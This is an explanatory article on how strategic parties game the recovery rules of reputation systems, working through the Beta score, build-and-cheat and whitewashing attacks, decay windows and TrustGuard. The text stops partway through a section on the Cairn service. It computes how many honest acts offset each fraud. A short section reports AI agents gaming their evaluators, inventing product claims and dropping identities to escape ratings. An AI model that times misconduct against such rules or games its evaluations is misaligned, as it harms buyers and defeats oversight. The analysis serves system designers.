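# Gaming reputation recovery rules by timing misbehaviour

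## Reputation scores and the rules for regaining trust

A reputation system collects reports about how people, firms or computer programs have behaved, combines them, and shows the result to anyone deciding whether to deal with those parties. Online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one. Their buyers paid strangers, often in another country, for goods too cheap to be worth a lawsuit, and a public record of past dealings partly took the place of courts.

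Reputation systems usually compute a reputation score from a party's record, which others use to decide whether to deal with that party. Many refuse to deal with anyone whose score is below a certain level, called a trust threshold. Most systems also let a lowered score rise again, because a score can fall when a parcel gets lost or a buyer misjudges, and because people who behaved badly sometimes stop. The system's recovery rule, or forgiveness schedule, determines how the score rises.

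A recovery rule lets honest sellers regain trust after bad luck. It also fixes how many good sales or months of waiting will make up for a fraud, so dishonest sellers can game the rule by planning their misbehaviour around that requirement.

### The Beta score

A simple and much-studied score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. It needs only a count of good and bad records:

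$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

A party with no record gets a neutral score of 1/2. A party with 18 good records and 2 bad ones gets 19/22, or about 0.86. This is slightly below its raw success rate of 0.90 because the formula in effect starts everyone with one imaginary good record and one imaginary bad one. The imaginary pair matters less as real records accumulate (180 good and 20 bad gives 0.896). It also means that a newcomer with a single good sale gets 2/3 rather than a perfect score.

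The formula comes from standard probability theory. It assumes that each dealing with a party goes well with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. After some good and bad outcomes, Bayes' rule turns that flat starting belief into a curve called a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. If the assumptions hold, the score is the probability that the next dealing will go well. Jøsang and Ismail also let partly satisfied customers split one record between good and bad, and let expensive transactions carry extra weight.

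The plain formula assumes a fixed probability, so it ignores the order of events. Two frauds committed yesterday lower the score exactly as much as two frauds from ten years ago. Jøsang and Ismail knew that parties change, so they added a forgetting factor that gives older records less weight. Neither version accounts for the possibility that a party checks its own score before deciding how to behave.

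### Prediction and punishment

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, distinguishes two functions that word of mouth has always served. The first is learning. Where some traders are honest or able and others are not, records help people tell them apart. The second is discipline, which matters even when everyone already knows what the traders are like, because a trader who fears losing business will refrain from cheating. Computer scientists have tended to emphasize learning. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, measure a system's success by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings.

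A reputation score can predict behaviour well but deter misconduct badly. If a courier misses a week of deliveries because the van broke down, and then buys a new van, a score meant only to predict reliability should recover almost at once. Such a score would also recover quickly for a courier who skipped the same deliveries to do a week of better-paid work elsewhere, because that work is over and the courier may be just as reliable next week. But a quick recovery in the second case would let every courier in town desert with almost no penalty.

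Dellarocas's model shows what discipline requires when there is nothing to learn. A seller takes payment and then decides whether to make an effort, which costs money. Effort lowers the chance that the buyer ends up with a bad product, but doesn't remove it. The buyer leaves a positive or negative rating, and later buyers bid less for the goods of a seller from whom they expect less effort. The seller will make the effort only if

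$$\delta\,(\beta - \alpha)\,L \;\geq\; c$$

Here *c* is the cost of effort, *α* and *β* are the chances of a bad outcome with and without effort, and *L* is the future income that a negative rating destroys. The discount factor, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now. If effort costs $10, one sale in ten goes wrong with effort and nine in ten without it, and *δ* is 0.9, a negative rating must cost the seller at least $10 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about $14, in future income.

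This condition doesn't require the $14 penalty to be spread over many sales. Dellarocas found that a system publishing only the most recent rating can support as much honest trade as one publishing a very long history, whether in summary or in full. The whole penalty can fall on the next sale, after which one positive rating restores the seller's reputation. The result depends on buyers valuing good products highly enough relative to the cost of effort, and on everyone knowing the seller's costs and abilities. Where buyers must still find out who is competent, they learn very little from one rating, and a long record is useful.

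With the same numbers, a seller who makes the effort every time still gets a bad outcome in one sale out of ten and loses the $14. The honest error rate is how often a well-meaning party ends up with a record of misbehaviour, through accident or false report. Any rule harsh enough to deter cheats also penalises honest parties in proportion to this rate.

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) derives the rating system that gets the most effort out of a worker whose career depends on it. Under that system, working harder can lower some of the worker's later ratings, which would be unlikely if the system were designed only to forecast.

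### Three ways back to trust

A party with a damaged score can raise it again by behaving well. A restaurant that served a run of bad meals, for example, can collect good reviews until the bad ones no longer dominate. Suppose trust requires a Beta score of at least 0.85. A party with 18 good records and 2 bad ones is just above the threshold, and a third bad record lowers its score to 19/23, or 0.83. Four more good records raise the score to 23/27, or 0.852, and others resume doing business with the party.

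A participant can also regain trust by waiting for past misbehaviour to stop counting. Penalty points on a driving licence, for example, lapse after a few years, whether the motorist has driven carefully or not driven at all. A score's memory window is the period of past conduct it takes into account. When Dellarocas studied eBay, each seller's summary card covered the most recent six months. Other systems have no fixed cutoff and gradually give each record less weight.

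A party with a bad score can also start again under a new name. For example, a builder whose company has attracted complaints can close it and open another. Under the Beta score, a new name starts at 0.5, so switching improves the score of any party with more bad records than good ones. If the threshold for trust is 0.85, the builder still needs to build up a good record under the new name. The benefit of switching therefore depends on how the system treats newcomers, and its designers may have set those rules with honest newcomers in mind.

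Most real systems offer more than one of these routes. A Beta score with a forgetting factor lets users regain trust by earning it or by waiting. If anyone can open an account, users can also take the third route and start over with a new one, whether or not the designers intended that.

### The strategic agent

A strategic agent is a party that knows the recovery rule, or can infer it from how scores change, and times its misbehaviour accordingly. It compares what it would gain by cheating now with what it would lose later from a lower score, multiplying later amounts by its discount factor once for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a $100 loss counts as $90 if it comes next period and about $35 if it comes in ten periods. An impatient agent gives little weight to a punishment spread over years. A patient agent gives it more weight, but is also willing to build up a score for years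 in order to exploit it at the end.

*TrustGuard*, a 2005 design for peer-to-peer networks by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, describes such a party as an opportunistic player who cheats whenever cheating is advantageous, and contrasts it with a "commitment type" that consistently behaves well. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu call the opportunist malicious, but Hoffman and colleagues would call it selfish and keep "malicious" for attackers who want to hurt other participants or bring the system down. The party meant here is the selfish kind, which has no grudge against anyone and behaves impeccably for as long as that benefits it.

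Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, point out that designers typically tested their reputation scores on simulated traders who either behaved the same way all the time or cheated at random. Averages handle such traders well. The Beta score of someone who cheats at random half the time drifts towards 0.5, and buyers leave. Averages work poorly against a seller who chooses when to cheat. For example, a seller could make 18 honest sales at $10 each and then cheat on two sales at $1,000 each. If every sale counts equally, the score is 0.86, the same as for a slightly clumsy seller who lets down two customers in twenty at random, but the cheating seller's customers have lost $2,000 of the $2,180 they paid.

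Kerr and Cohen built a simulated market to see whether attackers could exploit such weaknesses. It had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest, 250 who cheated half the time at random, and 250 attackers who followed whichever strategy was being tested. Buyers discovered a fraud 14 days after paying and, where the system relied on reports, always reported truthfully, which is very favourable to a reputation system. The attackers still cheated profitably under a number of published systems just by choosing which sales to honour and when to open new accounts, without hacking or collusion. One attacker in every three sellers is a high proportion, but Kerr and Cohen argue that successful cheating would attract imitators anyway, and that a protection that works only when few people test it is not worth much.

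Salehi-Abari and White (2010) state in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* that an agent can beat several trust models by cheating cyclically if it knows the details of the model. Kerr and Cohen's attackers succeeded without knowing which system they faced, or even what general kind it was. Keeping the rule secret may slow down an agent that wants to cheat as much as the rule allows, but on this evidence it won't stop cruder timing from working.

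### Names for the attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers serve files directly to one another. Serving files is a burden and downloading them isn't, so each user does best by downloading without serving. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) examined two ways of getting away with this. A "traitor" starts misbehaving under a well-regarded identity, while a "whitewasher" drops an identity and returns with a clean one. The 2009 version of a survey by Hoffman and colleagues included these and other tricks in a general classification.

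A build-and-cheat cycle repeatedly alternates good conduct that restores the score with bad conduct that uses it up. Srivatsa and colleagues call this "building and milking reputation", and others call it an oscillation or on-off attack. Salehi-Abari and White use "con-man" for the variant in which a single bad act follows each run of good ones. The terms are not quite interchangeable, since an oscillation attack in the Hoffman survey involves teams of colluders, one of which behaves well while the other cheats, until they swap roles.

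In a sleeper attack, someone behaves well for a long time in order to carry out one large betrayal. Jøsang and Ismail recount an early case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through.

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also defines it this way. The 2009 survey uses the term more broadly, for any weakness in the system that lets an attacker repair a reputation and continue attacking. The narrow sense is more useful because defending against attackers who change identities requires different measures from defending against those who wait for their reputations to recover.

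Some related attacks speed up recovery without being recovery strategies themselves. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once, which can give each other good records faster than honest trade would. Slander, or false reports against others, raises the honest error rate. Kerr and Cohen add reputation lag, where a seller cheats many buyers before the first complaint arrives, and exit, where a seller about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation.

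Hoffman and colleagues also note that the better a system resists oscillation, the harder it becomes for newcomers and past offenders to gain acceptance. Some of those apparent offenders are honest computers that had a bad network connection for an hour.

### AI agents as sellers

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now sell services and collect ratings for them. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes emerging marketplaces where agents debug software, write patches and audit security, and warns that agents can optimise against the procedures that evaluate them. According to *AgentValve* (2026), public registries where agents can leave feedback on each other have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. An agent instructed to maximise sales has a reason to work out a recovery rule, which a human seller may never bother to do. In the experiments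 in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acting as merchants have to work out such a rule themselves. Each sees its star rating and its notes from earlier rounds, but isn't told that invented product claims lower the rating. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that a misbehaving firm may face lawsuits or exclusion, whereas the controller of an agent with an open-registration identity can abandon it and launch another at relatively low cost.

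## Recovery earned by good behaviour, and the cycle that exploits it

The most direct way to exploit earned recovery is the build-and-cheat cycle. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), illustrate this with a miller who delivers 50 kg of flour a day to a bakery. After ten good deliveries the baker doubles the order, and the miller sends 100 kg of poor flour at the usual price. The baker notices and goes back to ordering 50 kg, but doubles the order again after ten more good deliveries, and the miller cheats again. Only one delivery in eleven is bad, but it contains a sixth of the flour because the miller cheats when the order is largest.

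A year later, Salehi-Abari and White analysed this strategy mathematically in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*. Their agent behaves well until its score reaches a threshold, *Tc*, cheats once, and then repeats the cycle. They calculated how many good acts the agent needs between offences under four published kinds of score, and checked whether that number changes as offences accumulate. They considered only what one party learns from its own dealings with another, so false reports from third parties play no role.

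### The price under a Beta score

For a Beta score, the price follows from a few lines of algebra. Let *g* be the number of good records plus one, and *n* the total number of records plus two, so that the score is *g*/*n*. When the agent cheats, its score is *Tc*, which means that *g* = *Tc* × *n*. The offence adds 1 to *n* and nothing to *g*. Each good act afterwards adds 1 to both. After *θ* good acts the score is back at the threshold if

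$$\frac{T_c\,n + \theta}{n + 1 + \theta} = T_c$$

Multiplying out gives *Tc n* + *θ* = *Tc n* + *Tc* + *Tc θ*. The *Tc n* terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\theta = \frac{T_c}{1 - T_c}$$

Offsetting one bad act takes 4 good acts at a threshold of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. These numbers are what one would expect of an average, where a score of 0.9 means roughly nine good records in every ten, so each bad record needs nine good ones to balance it.

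Because *n* cancels, the number of good acts needed to recover from an offence does not depend on the length of the record. A longer record does make the offence less visible, however. An agent with 8 good records and no bad ones has a score of 0.9, and one offence lowers it to 0.82. An agent with 89 good records and 9 bad ones also has a score of 0.9, but another offence lowers it only to 0.891. Both need nine good acts to recover, but a buyer who sees scores rounded to one decimal place would not notice the second agent's offence.

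In the full proofs, Salehi-Abari and White assume that the score is exactly *Tc* when the agent cheats, and say this simplification needs more investigation. Real scores move in jumps and usually overshoot *Tc* a little. For a Beta score the assumption is harmless, because any surplus stays on the record and counts towards the next recovery. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the agent needs an average of 2.33 good acts per offence, which it achieves by doing two good acts after each of two offences and three after the third.

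A more serious gap is that the other party in Salehi-Abari and White's simulations computes a trust score but doesn't act on it. It plays tit-for-tat, which means it starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. If everyone instead refused to deal with an agent whose score was below the threshold of 0.9, the agent could never do the nine good acts that would bring it back.

But an agent that foresees this can do its good acts in advance. If it does 17 before its first offence, the offence lowers its score to 18/20, or exactly 0.9. After that, it still needs nine good acts for each further offence, but its score stays at or above the threshold. Like every honest newcomer, the agent needs someone to deal with it at the start, when its score is 0.5.

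### Three other trust models

Yu and Singh, in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* (2000), proposed a score that runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. Once the score is positive, each good act closes a fixed fraction, *a*, of the gap between the score and 1. An offence reduces the score by an amount that depends on a negative number, *b*. If the score is at least as large as the size of *b*, the offence divides the gap by 1 + *b*.

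Suppose that *a* is 0.1, *b* is −0.2 and the agent cheats at a score of 0.8. The gap widens from 0.2 to 0.25. Good acts then shrink it to 0.225, 0.2025 and 0.182, so two aren't quite enough and three are more than enough. In general, the good acts must shrink the gap by as much as the offence widened it, so (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *θ* times must equal 1 + *b*. Taking logarithms gives

$$\theta = \frac{\ln(1+b)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

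which is 2.12 for these numbers. With a smaller reward and a harsher penalty (*a* = 0.025 and *b* = −0.35), it is 17.0. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that cheats at 0.95 needs no more good acts per offence than one that cheats at 0.5.

Agents can recover easily even from a penalty much larger than the reward for good behaviour. In their 2009 simulations, Salehi-Abari and White set the penalty step *b* to −0.5 and the reward step *a* to 0.05, a tenfold difference in size. By the formula, 13.5 good acts make up for one offence. Over 400 dealings, agents that did 20, 30 or 40 good acts per offence all ended up classed as trustworthy partners.

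Lopsided steps like these are still in use. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is a platform for training AI agents in situations that mix cooperation and competition. In some of its environments, trust falls in steps of 0.30 and rises in steps of 0.10, based on research suggesting that people need about three good experiences to make up for a bad one. With those steps, Yu and Singh's formula would require 3.4 good acts to make up for one bad act. The platform also keeps a second score that changes more slowly.

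The other two models are weighted averages in which a good act counts as 1 and an offence as −1. In Regret, a model by Sabater and Sierra, a record's weight grows with its position in the sequence, so the tenth record counts ten times as much as the first. The price creeps up as the record gets longer, but Salehi-Abari and White show that it always stays below

$$\frac{1 + T_c}{1 - T_c}$$

An agent that cheats at a score of 0.8 needs about 6.7 good acts to recover if it has had ten dealings, and 8.6 if it has had a hundred. The number never reaches 9, however many dealings it has had. A score of 0.8 on this scale corresponds to nine good records in ten, so this limit equals the number of good acts needed under the Beta system at a score of 0.9.

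FIRE, a model by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, makes old records fade exponentially. A parameter *λ* sets the speed, with small values meaning fast fading. The price is

$$\theta = \lambda \ln\!\left(\frac{2e^{1/\lambda} - 1 - T_c}{1 - T_c}\right) - 1$$

At a threshold of 0.8 this comes to 4.4 good acts for *λ* = 4 and 7.8 for *λ* = 32. With faster fading, an offence lowers the score more. An agent with a long record drops from 0.8 to about 0.40 when *λ* is 4, but only to about 0.74 when *λ* is 32. The good acts that follow also count for more, so the agent recovers sooner, and a designer who shortens the memory to catch cheats faster also lets them cheat more often.

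### A price that does not rise

None of these formulas includes the number of past offences. Under Beta, FIRE and Yu and Singh, the amount of good behaviour needed to recover from an offence is constant. Under Regret, it has a ceiling that an agent can meet every time. The agent can therefore continue the cycle for as long as it stays in the market. This is the main result of Salehi-Abari and White, whose own model, AER, prevents this by making trust harder to regain after every offence.

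Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, reached the same result in a different setting. Their agents compete and can report rivals for breaking rules. Each agent has a Beta-type score that reflects how many of its reports turned out to be valid. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is also the score at which a single report is enough to trigger a check. At that score, the Beta formula implies that two valid reports make up for one false one, and Ye and Steinhardt find the same. If each false report counts three times, the number of valid reports needed rises to six and stays there, so a larger fixed penalty makes the cycle longer but doesn't end it.

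Calling the nine good sales the "price" of a fraud is slightly misleading, because an honest seller would make them anyway and earn a normal profit on each, and so does the cheat. They set the cheat back only if they lose money or delay the next fraud by longer than the cheat would like. Otherwise the rule does less to punish fraud than to limit it to one in every ten sales. Under a threshold of 0.9, a seller with 100 sales a day can commit ten frauds a day, while a seller with one sale a month has to wait ten months between frauds.

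In their AAAI paper, Salehi-Abari and White call a model vulnerable if an attacker can remain trusted, whether or not it makes any money. Later in 2010, in *DART*, they added the condition that the attacker must do better than trustworthy agents. If the attacker's ordinary sales continue as before, any fraud that pays more than an honest sale meets that condition. If buyers stay away for a while after each fraud, the lost sales count against the attacker, and whether it does better depends on the market as well as on the formula.

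### What the agent has to know

Salehi-Abari and White distinguish three levels of vulnerability. At the low level, the attack works only for some settings of the model, and the agent must know what they are. At the medium level, it works for every setting, but the agent must know which one is in use. At the high level, it works for every setting, even if the agent knows nothing about them.

| Model | Range of score | Price depends on | Example price | Level |
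|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0 to 1 | *Tc* | 9 at *Tc* = 0.9 | High |
| Regret | −1 to 1 | *Tc*, and slightly on length of record | under 9 at *Tc* = 0.8 | High |
| FIRE | −1 to 1 | *Tc* and *λ* | 5.8 at *Tc* = 0.8, *λ* = 8 | Medium |
| Yu and Singh | −1 to 1 | *a* and *b* | 2.1 at *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.2 | Medium |

The Beta and Regret models are at the high level because the agent can calculate a sufficient number of good acts from *Tc* alone, which it chooses itself. For FIRE it also needs *λ*, which the designer chooses, and for Yu and Singh's model it needs *a* and *b*.

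The difference between the medium and high levels is probably small in practice. Even with a Beta score, the agent has to guess how high a score its partners require. If it aims for 0.95 when 0.9 would do, it performs 19 good acts per offence instead of nine, so it cheats less often but still cheats indefinitely. An agent that doesn't know *a* and *b* can also perform extra good acts to be safe. The attack still worked for the simulated agents that did 40 good acts per offence, about three times as many as necessary. On a site that shows sellers their own scores, the agent doesn't need a formula, because it can watch its score and cheat once the score has recovered.

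Hiding the settings wouldn't help for long. Staab and Engel point out in *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models* (2009) that an attacker can usually study a trust model for a long time and then attack under a different identity. They therefore recommend choosing the settings on the assumption that the attacker will know them and respond with the best available strategy.

### Which tenth

The Beta score describes the con-man's behaviour accurately on average. An agent that cheats once in ten dealings has a score of about 0.9. But the score gives the chance that the next deal will go well only if that chance is fixed. The con-man always behaves well when its score is below 0.9 and always cheats once it reaches 0.9, so buyers who wait for that score before dealing with it lose every time.

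Some of the other scores do misstate the average. With *λ* at 4 and a threshold of 0.8, a con-man under FIRE behaves well in about 81% of its dealings. A plain average on the same scale would be 0.63, yet its score is 0.8 whenever it cheats. The error can be much larger in Yu and Singh's model. When *a* is 0.1 and *b* is −0.2, it takes 2.12 good acts to offset one bad one. Salehi-Abari and White had to round this up to three for their agent, and the small surplus from each cycle accumulated until the score approached 1. Starting from 0.8, such an agent would reach 0.98 after a hundred dealings, 25 of them fraudulent. Cheating near the top of the scale barely lowers the score, for example from 0.99 to 0.9875.

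Even where the score is accurate, the threshold permits some harm because it has to allow a certain rate of failure, since honest parties fail too. Salehi-Abari and White describe an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a high rating. Even if the faults are deliberate, the record looks just like that of an honest seller whose factory has a 2% defect rate. A Beta threshold of 0.99 would require 99 good acts for each offence, but it would also shut out the honest seller.

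The formulas ignore accidental failures, which use up part of this tolerance. If 5% of an agent's honest deals fail anyway, then at a threshold of 0.9 it can cheat only about once in 19 deals.

Tolerating some failures can be reasonable when they all do about the same damage. Staab and Engel consider networks of borrowed computers that do jobs such as rendering video, where a small share of wrong results is acceptable. A computer that deliberately spoils the permitted share of frames does about as much damage as one that fails at random, provided no frame matters much more than another.

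In a market, deals differ in value, and the agent can choose which ones to spoil. Suppose it makes nine honest deals worth 1 unit each, then takes payment for a tenth worth 50 units and delivers nothing. Its buyers have paid 59 units and lost 50 of them, or 85%. A careless seller who fails to deliver on one of the same ten deals, chosen at random, costs buyers 5.9 units on average. The two sellers have the same Beta score, but the con-man does more than eight times as much damage.

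Weighting each record by the value of the deal closes most of this gap. Jøsang and Ismail allowed for such weights, so the Beta score needs no new mathematics. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent would then need 450 units of honest trade to make up for stealing 50, which means 450 small deals or nine large ones. It could still repeat the cycle indefinitely, but over time it could steal no more than a tenth of the value it traded. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) includes a score of this kind and a test case in which a seller completes five deals at 700 each and cheats on a sixth at 2,000. The fraud is one deal in six but more than a third of the value traded, so the score falls further than it would after a small fraud.

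A provider can also choose whom to cheat on a basis other than value. *The Influence of Trust Score on Cooperative Behavior* (2019) describes a "playbook" attack, in which a provider gives bad service only to a subset of its customers and keeps both its revenue and its overall score. It could pick tourists who will never return, or people who rarely leave reviews. The proposed remedy is a personal score, which each customer computes from their own dealings with the provider, so someone who always gets bad service sees a bad score. A personal score doesn't protect the baker, who had a complete record of the miller's deliveries and kept doubling the order after every ten good ones.

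## Recovery by the passage of time, and how agents wait it out

When old records lose weight over time, an agent with a damaged score can recover by doing nothing. How long this takes and how far the score recovers depend on details of the formula that look like minor engineering choices.

### Why designers let records fade

Reputation systems usually discount old records because conduct changes. Jøsang and Ismail recommended adjusting the forgetting factor to how quickly the rated party is likely to change. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give the example of a program that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. An average over both modes describes neither, and just after a switch the last few responses predict the next one better than the last thousand do. They also note that if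 a party's success rate is fixed, discounting old records only throws away data.

*Internet 3.0* (2025), which proposes a ranking system for AI agents, simulates 100 agents, one of which suddenly gets worse and another suddenly better. It compares half-lives of 4, 8 and 16 rounds, where the half-life is the time after which a record counts half as much. With the shortest half-life, the worse agent fell in the ranking soonest and the better one rose soonest. With the longest, both moved smoothly but late. The better agent really had improved, but an agent that had only paused its cheating would produce the same good records and rise just as quickly.

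Storage is another reason. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that a long-standing member's history grows without limit, and so does the time needed to compute a score from it. This matters only for systems that need the history in order. Jøsang and Ismail keep only two running totals per party, one for good records and one for bad, and multiply both by the forgetting factor each time a new record arrives.

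A third reason to let bad records fade is mercy. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, consider wireless devices that pass on one another's messages. If all its neighbours shun a device, nobody observes it any more, so it cannot show that it now works. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore let its bad record fade during inactivity. This helps a device that dropped messages on purpose as much as one whose broken antenna has been repaired. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, warn that existing redemption schemes are vulnerable to misbehaviour disguised as temporary errors.

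### Windows and half-lives

A sliding window applies the Beta formula only to records younger than a fixed age. Each record counts in full up to that age and then not at all, much as a bankruptcy stays on a credit record until a date fixed by law. Exponential decay has no cutoff. A record of age *t* has the weight

$$2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the half-life. If *h* is 30 days, a fraud counts half after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and about a thousandth after 300.

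Under both rules, an agent can commit many more frauds without waiting proportionally longer. With a 180-day window, 20 frauds committed on the same day all drop out when a single fraud would have. With exponential decay, twice as many frauds need one more half-life to fade to the same weight, and ten times as many need 3.3 more. In the build-and-cheat cycle, by contrast, ten frauds require ten times as many good deals as one. An agent that intends to recover by waiting does best to cheat as many buyers as it can before the first complaints arrive, and then become inactive.

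Decay also limits how high a score can get. If each new record multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by *r*, their total weight never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*), however many records there are. This limit follows from the analysis by ElSalamouny and colleagues. When *r* = 0.9, the limit is 10, so even a party that has never failed anyone has a Beta score of at most 11/12, or about 0.917. A trust threshold of 0.95 would therefore exclude everyone.

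The worked example uses *r* = 0.5. After five good records the score is 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the plain Beta score, which has no decay. One bad record then lowers it to just under 0.5, whereas the plain Beta score would fall only to 0.75. Three more good records bring it back to 0.72. A short memory makes both the drop and the recovery quicker, as it does under FIRE, whose records also fade.

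### The clock and the count

The factor *r* applies once per record, while a half-life in days applies as time passes, even if no new records are added. The two are easy to confuse, but they make different kinds of cheating easier.

Jøsang and Ismail reduce a record's weight according to how many records follow it, regardless of how much time passes. With a decay factor of 0.9, a record loses half its weight after about 6.6 later records. An agent that stops trading keeps the score it had when it stopped, so waiting doesn't help it recover, but trading more often does. A seller with 100 sales a day halves the weight of a fraud in about an hour and a half, while an honest seller with one sale a month needs more than six months to halve the weight of an accidental failure.

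When a bad reputation fades with time alone, an agent can exploit this by staying idle, without serving customers or doing anything good. It loses only the business it would have done while waiting, which may be close to nothing after a fraud, because many buyers would have stayed away anyway.

How much an agent gains by waiting depends on whether the neutral starting point decays too. Buchegger and Le Boudec multiply both of a device's counts, including the imaginary records it started with, by the same factor after each idle period. If the factor is one half, counts of 18 bad and 2 good become 9 and 1, and the share of misbehaviour is still 90%. Neighbours classify the device by that share, so waiting alone doesn't get it readmitted under this formula, but waiting does make the next observation count for much more. Once the original counts have shrunk a hundredfold, to 0.18 and 0.02, one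 good act lowers the share to about 15%.

If the two imaginary records in a Beta score keep their full weight, the score itself drifts towards 1/2 as the real records fade. The agent can then get back to a newcomer's score by waiting, but cannot rise above it that way.

Some designers avoid basing recovery on elapsed time for this reason. *MiniRep* (2026) combines the answers of several AI agents that debate a question, and gives less weight to agents whose proposals look suspicious. Its cooldown lasts three tasks rather than a number of hours, and how fast an agent regains influence depends on the quality and risk of its later proposals.

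### TrustGuard

TrustGuard, by Srivatsa and colleagues, was an early attempt to build a score specifically against build-and-cheat cycles. It divides time into intervals and computes

$$\text{trust} = \alpha R + \beta H + \gamma\,(R - H)$$

*R* is the average rating in the current interval, and *H* is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier ones. The difference *R* − *H* shows whether the party is doing better or worse than before. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* determine how much each of these three counts. Engineers use the same combination of present, past and rate of change to control machinery, such as to keep an oven at a steady temperature.

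The weight *γ* is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves. In one simulation, *α* was 0.2, *β* was 0.8, and *γ* was 0.05 for a rise and 0.2 for a fall. With these settings, a party with a perfect history that suddenly cheats everyone drops from 1 to 0.6 in one interval, while a party with a uniformly bad history that suddenly treats everyone well climbs only from 0 to 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend setting the weight for falls above *β*, but in this simulation it was below. With a weight of 0.9 for falls, the first party would have dropped to the bottom of the scale at once.

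TrustGuard can also weight history pessimistically, giving each earlier interval a weight of 1/*R*, where *R* is its rating, so that an interval rated 0.1 counts ten times as much as a perfect one. Nine perfect intervals and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.91 but a pessimistic average of 0.53. The formula needs a minimum rating, because an interval rated exactly 0 would get infinite weight. When Srivatsa and colleagues compared the options, they found exponential weights about as lenient as a plain average and judged them unsuitable because the score rose so steeply once a node started behaving well.

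#### What an oscillating node pays

To compare designs, they defined the cost to a dishonest node as the share of transactions it carries out honestly minus its trust score, averaged over a long time. The node incurs a cost when it behaves better than its score suggests, as it must to rebuild its reputation, and gains when it behaves worse.

By this measure, an ordinary average does not penalize oscillation. The score lags behind the node's conduct, but over many cycles its average equals the node's average conduct, so undeserved distrust and undeserved trust cancel out. In the simulations, oscillating nodes incurred almost no penalty under a score without TrustGuard's safeguards, for every window length and period of oscillation. A score can meaningfully penalize oscillation only if it treats rises and falls, or good and bad intervals, unequally.

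Against nodes that oscillated with a period of 10, windows of 5, 10 and 15 intervals imposed costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Once the window was longer than the cycle, the record always included some of the node's most recent misbehaviour. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that a node that knows the window's length does best to oscillate with a period equal to it, because the system ignores older behaviour.

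The simulations suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, that the node's period should be at least as long as the window rather than exactly as long. They varied the window while keeping the period at 10, and the node did best when its period was twice the window. Some of the difference in results may come from the weights, since history had a weight of 0.8 with the shortest window and 0.9 with the longest.

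In further tests, nodes that switched between good and bad behaviour at random moments incurred 2.28 times the cost of nodes that switched on schedule. The figure was 2.08 times for nodes that moved between random levels of honesty, and 1.36 times for nodes that shifted smoothly between good and bad. The random nodes wasted good scores by not cheating as soon as they had them, and the smooth ones gave the score time to fall as their behaviour worsened. Good timing therefore helps a cheat even against a score designed to resist it.

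However, the cost measure ignores the size of each sale, so a node that cheats on large sales could have a high cost by this measure and still make a large profit.

#### Fading memories

A longer window means more storage, and TrustGuard reduces this by keeping older history in less detail. One stored value covers the most recent interval, the next covers the two before it, the next the four before those, and so on. With *m* values the system covers 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 intervals. After each interval, value number *j* (counting from 0) changes according to

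$$\text{new}_j = \frac{(2^j - 1)\,\text{old}_j + \text{old}_{j-1}}{2^j}$$

and the most recent rating goes into value 0. The value for a block of four intervals, for instance, keeps three quarters of its old content and takes one quarter from the value for the more recent block of two.

Srivatsa and colleagues tested this on nodes with an oscillation period of 100. With a simple window of 10 intervals, a node could cheat for a long time and have a clean record ten intervals after it stopped. Eight fading values covered about 256 intervals and prevented this. However, Srivatsa and colleagues note that a node can still erase its past by behaving well for 256 intervals. The cutoff is not completely sharp, because each update mixes old values instead of deleting them.

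Each extra value doubles the number of intervals covered, so 20 values would cover about a million. With this technique, storage limits therefore hardly justify a short memory. By storing eight values rather than 20, a designer shortens the time a cheat must wait.

### Cairn's three-day half-life

Most of TrustGuard's successors still measured memory in months or in number of dealings. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, chose three days. Their service, Cairn, lets AI agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. The short memory is meant to keep scores up to date with online services that change or break without notice, and to make reputations lapse unless other parties keep supplying fresh evidence.

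Suppose a party's good and bad ratings add up to *g* and *b*, and it then receives no more ratings for *t* days. Cairn first shrinks both totals:

$$G = g \cdot 2^{-t/3}, \qquad B = b \cdot 2^{-t/3}$$

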